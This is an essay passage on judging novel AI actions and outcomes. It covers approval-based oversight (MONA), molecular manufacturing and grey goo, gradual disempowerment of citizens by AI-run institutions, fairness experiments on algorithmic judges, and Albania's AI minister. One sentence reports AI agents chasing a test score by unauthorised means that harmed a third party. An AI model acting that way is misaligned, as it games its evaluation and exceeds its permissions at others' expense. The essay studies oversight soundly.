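Requiring approval also makes the agent give up good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

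### Tasks that need new means

People want advanced AI partly to solve problems that familiar methods have not, such as diseases without a cure. If a solution requires new means, a strict rule against new means gives up that benefit. Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping an AI close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They claim only that their approach could lead to decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

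The objection is strong against an outright ban, which would have ruled out human insulin made by microbes. It is weaker when the AI's job is to discover something and people can then decide whether to use it. An AI can design a new drug by reading papers, running calculations and writing a proposal, all of which are familiar steps. Chemists can then make a small amount, and doctors can test it in trials, a familiar procedure for unfamiliar substances. The AI can make the discovery without permission to treat patients in a new way. Discovery can't be separated from use like this when the task requires action faster than people can review it, or when nobody can tell whether the proposal is worth testing.

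A strange method also matters less when people can check the result completely. AlphaGo's move was safe to allow because the rules of Go define winning exactly and a bad move could only lose a game. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof even if nobody understands how the AI found it. However, checking the answer does not show what the AI did to get it. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents being tested in July had pursued a score by unauthorised means that harmed a third party.

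Requiring approval for unfamiliar steps rules out fewer useful plans than banning them, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend approving an action if the overseer can see why it would help, even if the overseer could not finish the task alone. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that their pessimistic agent, at 99% pessimism, should be able to use any pattern the evidence makes more than 99% certain, and they suspect that people miss such patterns very often. If so, cautious agents could still do a good deal that people have not managed, although neither argument comes with a test on a hard scientific problem.

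How much caution is worth paying for depends on the possible harm. Suppose an unfamiliar step is worth 10 units more than the familiar alternative if it works, and has a 1% chance of a hidden fault. A review costs 1 unit, catches 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps. The expected gains over the familiar alternative are then:

| Harm if the fault occurs | Allow without review | Allow only after review | Forbid |
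|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −40.1 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 50,000 | −490.1 | −41.6 | 0 |

If the harm is 50, the review isn't worth the effort. If it is 5,000, review is the best choice, and if it is 50,000, the reviewer misses too much, so the overseer should forbid the step. A penalty equal to the expected harm would be 0.5, 50 or 500 units, and the AI would take the step only in the first case. But someone has to estimate the harm to set that penalty, and for an unfamiliar step the estimate may be wrong by more than the differences between the rows.

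A contained trial can change which row applies. If engineers can test the nanomachine where a fault would cause a loss of 50 units instead of 50,000, they can allow the trial while still forbidding general use, then use the results to revise the 1% estimate.

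## Two worked cases: molecular manufacturing and AI-run institutions

Nobody has built a nanomachine that can make a meal, so engineers can't run a contained trial of one, and anyone judging molecular manufacturing has to work from a proposal. AI-run institutions partly exist already, since algorithms screen job applications and advise judges on bail, but no country has handed its courts and ministries over to them. Judging either case takes the same steps: describing the end state, asking what remains when the task is done, finding out whether people value the means, estimating the side effects, and reaching a verdict.

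### Building goods from molecules

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). A chemist normally mixes molecules in a flask and lets them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would press each reactive molecule against a growing structure at a chosen point, so that a bond forms only there. Small machines would make tiny parts, and larger machines would join them into blocks, in stages, until the product was big enough to hold. His detailed designs were for stiff materials such as diamond. A burrito is soft, wet and full of complicated biological molecules, so it would be much harder to make than a bicycle frame.

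As of October 2026, no such factory exists. Physicists can move single atoms, and in 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 of them. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids in the order a gene specifies, but both examples are a long way from a general factory. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build one, because the "fingers" needed to control every atom in a reaction would not fit into the space and would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers and still place molecules reliably. Enzymes and ribosomes are good evidence that machines can position the molecules that cells use, in water, but much weaker evidence about diamond.

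People began to worry about machines that copy themselves because ordinary goods contain so many atoms. A 400-gram burrito contains about $4\times10^{25}$. A device that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to make one burrito, and finishing within an hour would take about $10^{16}$ devices. People could never build that many one at a time, but if each device could build another like itself, a single device would become enough after 54 doublings.

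### Self-replication and the 2004 replies

Drexler himself warned in 1986 that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The scenario became known as grey goo. It meets Taleb and colleagues' test for ruin, because the harm would spread everywhere and nobody could undo it.

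In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need such machines. Drexler (2004) summarised the point in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. A factory could still make the parts of a second factory, so capacity could keep doubling. But each factory would stay where its owners put it, run on purified chemicals and take its instructions from outside. A machine that ate the biosphere would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies from that. Someone would have to design all of these abilities into one tiny package, whereas a factory needs only the ability to build copies from materials supplied to it.

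This reply deals with accidents better than with malice. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and bring little gain, and they wanted a ban on anything resembling one. They thought weapons were a bigger problem, because they would be easier to make and more likely to attract money.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology in the same year. They had heard no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and were more concerned about loose nanoparticles. They recommended that companies avoid releasing these as far as possible until scientists knew more, and that regulators treat nanoscale forms of chemicals as new substances, the opposite of what the US inventory later did. In the 22 years since, nobody has built a machine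 of the kind Drexler described. But the report was about what people might develop soon, so it would be of no use to an overseer whose AI had just designed a working factory. Phoenix and Drexler's argument would still be useful then, because it was about what a factory would need if one were possible.

### One product made once

Suppose engineers build a factory, make one burrito and take the factory apart. The end state includes the burrito, some waste, and whatever the engineers learned. That knowledge is easy to leave out of the description, but taking the factory apart doesn't remove it. If the factory was the first of its kind, other people now know that one can work, and some will try to build their own. The thousandth such factory would change little.

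Whether people care how a product is made probably depends on the product. Many diners would probably call the burrito unnatural, although the experiments on natural food suggest that fewer would find it unacceptable. Few people are likely to care how a machine made a bicycle frame.

The precision of the method might reduce the risk of side effects. Suppose the factory misplaces one atom in a trillion. The burrito would contain about 40 trillion mistakes, but if each one spoiled a single molecule the size of a typical drug, the spoiled molecules would weigh about 30 billionths of a gram in total. Their share of the burrito's weight would be roughly a million times smaller than the suspect compound's share of a typical lot of the contaminated tryptophan. A design mistake would be far more serious, since the factory would put the same wrong molecule into every burrito, possibly in large amounts.

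Inspection would also work better for some products than for others. A bicycle frame made of one solid material has a simple specification, so engineers could check the frame against it and test the frame until it broke. If the factory is gone and the know-how was already common, the frame is a familiar outcome. A burrito contains thousands of kinds of molecules, which people absorb. Without a record of anyone eating molecularly manufactured food, it makes sense to treat the first burrito as novel until toxicologists have tested some and volunteers have eaten some.

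### A world that keeps the factory

Most advocates of molecular manufacturing wanted production to stay in factories. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed fairly large, self-contained factories under central control. They argued that such a factory would pose no inherent danger and that people could use it widely.

Suppose one of these factories makes a family's lunch and stays in the kitchen. "A burrito on a plate" still accurately describes the lunch, but the kitchen now also contains a machine that can make many other things. If its owners let it make another factory every day, and each new factory did the same, there would be over a thousand after ten days and over a billion after thirty, provided people supplied enough material and energy. The world could be very different a month after that lunch, even if no machine had escaped or copied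 itself without an order.

Central control would prevent this only while the locks worked, and many people could make weapons if they failed. The locks would also let a few people decide what everyone else may make, giving them an extraordinary hold over the economy. People have little experience of living with either situation.

Even on the outcome-only view, the means have made the end state unfamiliar here, because the machine is still in the kitchen. Its presence is a fact about the kitchen, as a loaded gun's would be, and it is hard to think of a reason to count the plate as part of the end state but not the machine. Someone might object that a capability is not part of an end state, since a kitchen knife can kill and its presence doesn't make dinner novel. But people have lived with knives for a very long time and know what to expect from them.

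The result also depends on the measure. Relative reachability, which penalizes lost options, would give the kept factory a score of zero because a factory adds options. A frequency measure applied to end states would flag the factory if the description of the end state included it.

Keeping the factory is therefore novel on both the outcome-only view and the precautionary view, even though the burrito is ordinary. An overseer should treat "make this burrito" and "leave a factory in the kitchen" as separate requests, and approving the first gives no reason to approve the second. Keeping a factory could stop being novel after people had lived with factories for a generation, as happened with electricity.

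### The same services with few people

In the second case, courts settle disputes, ministries issue permits and firms sell groceries much as they do today, but AI systems do nearly all the work. A citizen who looks only at the permit and the groceries would notice no difference.

These institutions never finish their task, so someone has to choose when to describe the end state. The description "the same services" would fit both a week and thirty years after the switch to AI. After a week, a country could still call its judges and clerks back. After thirty years, few people might remember how to run a court, and the government might get most of its revenue from companies that employ almost nobody.

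The phrase also assumes something that evidence on existing tools doesn't support in general. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that people's predictions about defendants are sometimes as accurate and fair as an algorithm's and sometimes less so. In one study it covers, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk, which suggests that an algorithm could be more consistent. But another study found that a risk-assessment tool made more false predictions of reoffending than the judges did, and that its recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh. Replacing judges would therefore change who goes to jail, for better or worse, and the description should include those changes.

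Firms might depart further from what they do now. In Stuart's *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI chief executive whose job is to enrich shareholders turns the company over to making teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the share price falls to zero, but the shareholders own the only ones in existence and gain status and useful companions. Most people have no settled view about half-sentient teddies, so they can't easily judge whether the plan was acceptable. The AI delivers value of a sort to shareholders, but hardly the same service. The rest of this case assumes that the services do stay the same, because the means matter most then.

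### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep institutions working in their interest in two ways. They do so explicitly by voting, suing, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and so have to look after them to some extent even when nobody insists. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

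Suppose, using invented figures, that a government spends 10 units a year on each citizen's schooling and health, and that the resulting healthier, better educated workforce pays 15 more per citizen in tax. Even rulers who cared nothing for citizens would gain 5 by spending. If AI did most of the work and the extra tax fell to 2, they would lose 8. Citizens would then have schools and clinics only if the rulers wanted to provide them or could be forced to.

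Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are the closest existing example. Their governments need less tax from citizens and can use this income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could produce a similar result and also weaken the remaining checks. Officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Surveillance could stop protests before they begin. Laws that AI systems write and interpret might become too complicated for people to challenge without help from another AI.

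This can happen even if every AI system does what its owners ask. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals, so each replaces people for reasons that look sensible at the time. As a result, the institutions as a whole can come to need citizens less and less. An overseer who approved each step separately, because each ministry still delivered its services, would miss this change in the same way as someone who tested fertiliser one sack at a time.

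Using one institution to fix another may only move the problem. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But democratic governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed their taxes. If citizens depended on the state for their income instead, it would gain power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild result from a severe one. In the mild one, the state might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime and better public services, while elections gradually stop affecting what it does. In the severe one, people can no longer secure food, land or basic freedoms. The mild result is harder to judge for novelty because the services people receive are as good as before or better.

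### Replies to the disempowerment argument

One reply is that institutions often serve people they do not need. Pensioners pay less tax than they did when they worked, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy with generous public services. Explicit control can evidently survive when a group contributes little, or when much of the state's money comes from elsewhere. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still relies on its people to run them. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. These examples show that institutions can keep serving people after they stop depending on them in one way, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if institutions stopped depending on people in nearly every way at once.

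The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn each new capability into products and reorganise their work around them, and they go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time specifying, supervising and checking what AI does. On this view, an institution with few people is unlikely to appear soon, and society would have time to correct its mistakes along the way.

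Hiring offers some evidence about speed. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of US organisations that used AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The figures show quick adoption in one field, but they don't measure how much authority people gave up, because an organisation that uses AI to draft a job advert counts as much as one that lets it reject applicants.

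Slow change would help only if people used the time. If each firm and ministry still has a reason to replace people, a slower process may have the same result, and thirty years is long enough for a profession to disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that careless automation is expensive and often illegal, which gives organisations a reason to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' worry depends on that reason weakening as the systems improve.

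*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection has some force, because mass unemployment or an unpopular automated police force might well cause a political crisis long before citizens became powerless. That crisis could lead voters to restore human control or a frightened government to automate faster. So the assumption makes the forecast less certain, but it does little to make the outcome more familiar if a country reaches it.

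### How fair people find human and AI decisions

Kulveit and colleagues discuss what might follow from removing people. Experiments can test whether citizens want people there in the first place, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, come close to the right design. They gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who seeks a refund for a camera, bail before a trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every version. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm, described as highly competent, had made the decision. The stories also varied in whether he got a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

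Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair, on a scale from 1 to 7, when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. The gap was not reliably larger for sentencing than for the refund over a smudged lens, although only sentencing calls for moral judgement.

A second experiment used the bail story with 5,086 people. They rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than a person, and a hearing and understandable reasoning each raised perceived fairness by about 0.29 points. Participants therefore found an algorithm that offered both roughly as fair as a person who offered neither.

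Participants' beliefs differed even though the result of the case was the same for everyone. An exploratory analysis linked the gap more to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than to doubts that the man had a say or that anyone understood him. Many participants apparently worried about results in general, even though they had read that the algorithm was very accurate. Someone who holds the outcome-only view can cite this finding and predict that the gap will close as people see algorithms perform well. But the analysis can't rule out that some people rate machine judges as inaccurate because they dislike them.

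Later work looked for ways to close the gap. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement with different degrees of automation. People rated fully automated decisions lowest and preferred machine predictions combined with a good deal of human involvement. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that giving reasons for a public decision made it seem fairer, whether a human or a machine made it, and that reasons tailored to the individual helped automated decisions more than human ones.

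In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how much human involvement is enough to close this gap. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, a person consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. This closed the gap even when the person barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, a difference that an average across all participants would have hidden.

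It is hard to know what participants valued. If they wanted someone to think about the defendant, a glance at a screen should not have satisfied them. Perhaps they wanted a person who could take the blame, or assumed the review was more careful than the description implied. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The preference is evidence that the description should include a person's role, but an institution could satisfy survey respondents while giving people almost nothing.

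Wang and colleagues come closer to separating the value of procedure from the value of accuracy. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and this rate varied independently of everything else. The table gives the average change in the chance that someone chose a system.

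| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person decides, with AI suggestions or screening | 27.2 |
| Applicants can ask a person to review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

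Involving a person affected applicants' choices about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. If applicants took the stated error rates at face value, they chose the person for some reason other than accuracy, because those rates already accounted for it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people valued procedures more when errors were more common. People valued an appeal almost equally at all three error rates, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more from a system that made three times as many. The advantage of human involvement was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest, which is also not what an interest in correcting errors would predict.

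These results count against the idea that people care about procedure only because of its effects, but they don't refute it. Participants may have suspected that appeals work badly where errors are common, which could have cancelled out the greater need for them. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were also hypothetical, and someone who had waited six months for an appeal might value it less. Every feature was free, and the participants came from an online panel.

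None of these experiments included a decision by an older automatic procedure, such as a fixed points table, which would be the equivalent of the frozen-food burrito. They therefore can't show whether people object to AI in particular or to the absence of a human decision-maker. If they object to the absence, one automated decision is not very novel, since people have lived with speed cameras and credit scores for decades. A country where no person decides anything important would be new to them in either case.

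### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to offer a real test. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, to oversee public procurement (EUISS, 2025). His reasons were that nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A week later the avatar addressed parliament. In response to those who thought a minister had to be human, it said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

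The test has not yet happened. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Rama still planned in August 2026 for Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and the government had not fully explained how. So nearly a year after Diella's appointment, there is no record of AI-run procurement to compare with human procurement.

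The government has further expanded its plans to include 83 AI assistants, each for one member of parliament, which it expected to have working by the end of 2026 (McCarthy Tétrault, *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*). They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses in debates. The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies misusing them.

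IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the tenders under suspicion. Even if the charges fail, they show that calling Diella "immune to bribes" overlooks the people who choose its data, write its criteria and can change its settings. An institution that replaces a minister with software moves some of the minister's discretion to those people, whom citizens may find harder to identify and remove. Describing the means as "an AI decides" would leave them out.

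### A verdict on AI-run institutions

Whether the outcome is novel depends on how much of society the change covers. Suppose one small-claims court uses an AI system, gives individual reasons and lets either side appeal to a judge who has time to read the file. The evidence suggests that many people would find this about as fair as a hurried human court. The country would still have judges, and it could end the experiment if the decisions turned out badly. The outcome is close to familiar, as long as its description includes the right to a human decision and people can use that right in practice.

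A whole state run this way is a novel outcome, even if every service is excellent. Citizens would depend on institutions that no longer depended on them, which would be new for almost everyone. This counts as novel even on the outcome-only view, because the end state includes who can overrule the government, just as it included the factory in the kitchen. Describing the outcome only as "the same services" leaves this out.

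A separate reason is how people feel about the means. Citizens may value having a say regardless of the results, as research on procedural utility suggests, and they may also value having a human make the decision. By contrast, most objections to a nanofactory that made one bicycle frame and then disappeared would be only about safety.

The two cases also differ in how hard they are to reverse. If a factory has made no copies, its owners can switch it off and take it apart, and the kitchen is much as it was. To undo an AI-run state, people would need enough power to insist on the change, as well as trained judges, clerks and managers, some of whom take decades to train. A device left behind adds options that may be dangerous. Removing people from institutions instead destroys options that may be valuable, and relative reachability could also miss this loss because it counts the states that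 the agent can reach, not those that citizens can.

### What the two judges still disagree about

Suppose a judge who holds the outcome-only view and one who holds the precautionary view accept all of these descriptions. Both would list the factory if it stays and the citizens' loss of power if it occurs, so they would agree about the world that keeps its factories and about the state that has escaped its citizens' control.

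The two judges would still disagree about the burrito from the dismantled factory. The outcome-only judge would call it familiar once it had passed a demanding inspection. The precautionary judge would also want a record of people eating such food, in case the inspectors had looked for the wrong things. Better inspection would reduce their disagreement, and could largely resolve it for the bicycle frame.

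Institutions are much harder to inspect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and the AI share of economic output. They also admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. A government that obeys voters because it must will hold the same elections and issue the same permits as one that obeys them because it happens to agree. The two behave differently only when the government wants something the voters oppose, which may not happen for years. The outcome-only judge might call the outcome familiar after ten years of good service. The precautionary judge would reply that ten years without a serious conflict is very little evidence of how the government would act in one.

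The outcome-only judge and the precautionary judge could agree on a test. Once a year, a ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and have people do the work, and an independent court could order the government to reverse a policy the government wanted to keep. If the ministry still issued permits and the government complied, the outcome-only judge would have a better inspection and the precautionary judge would have the start of a track record. If nobody remembered how to issue a permit, both would learn that the services had changed.
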